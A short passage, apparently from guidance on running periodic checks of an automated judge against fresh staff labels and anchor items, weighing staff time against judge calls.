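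The checks mainly take staff time, because staff must produce about 2,400 fresh labels a year. A team that can run only one monthly check should probably keep the fresh labels, because they reveal a growing gap between judge and staff whatever its cause. Dropping the anchors would save only a few hundred judge calls a month and leave the team with no quick way to tell whether the judge or the replies had changed.
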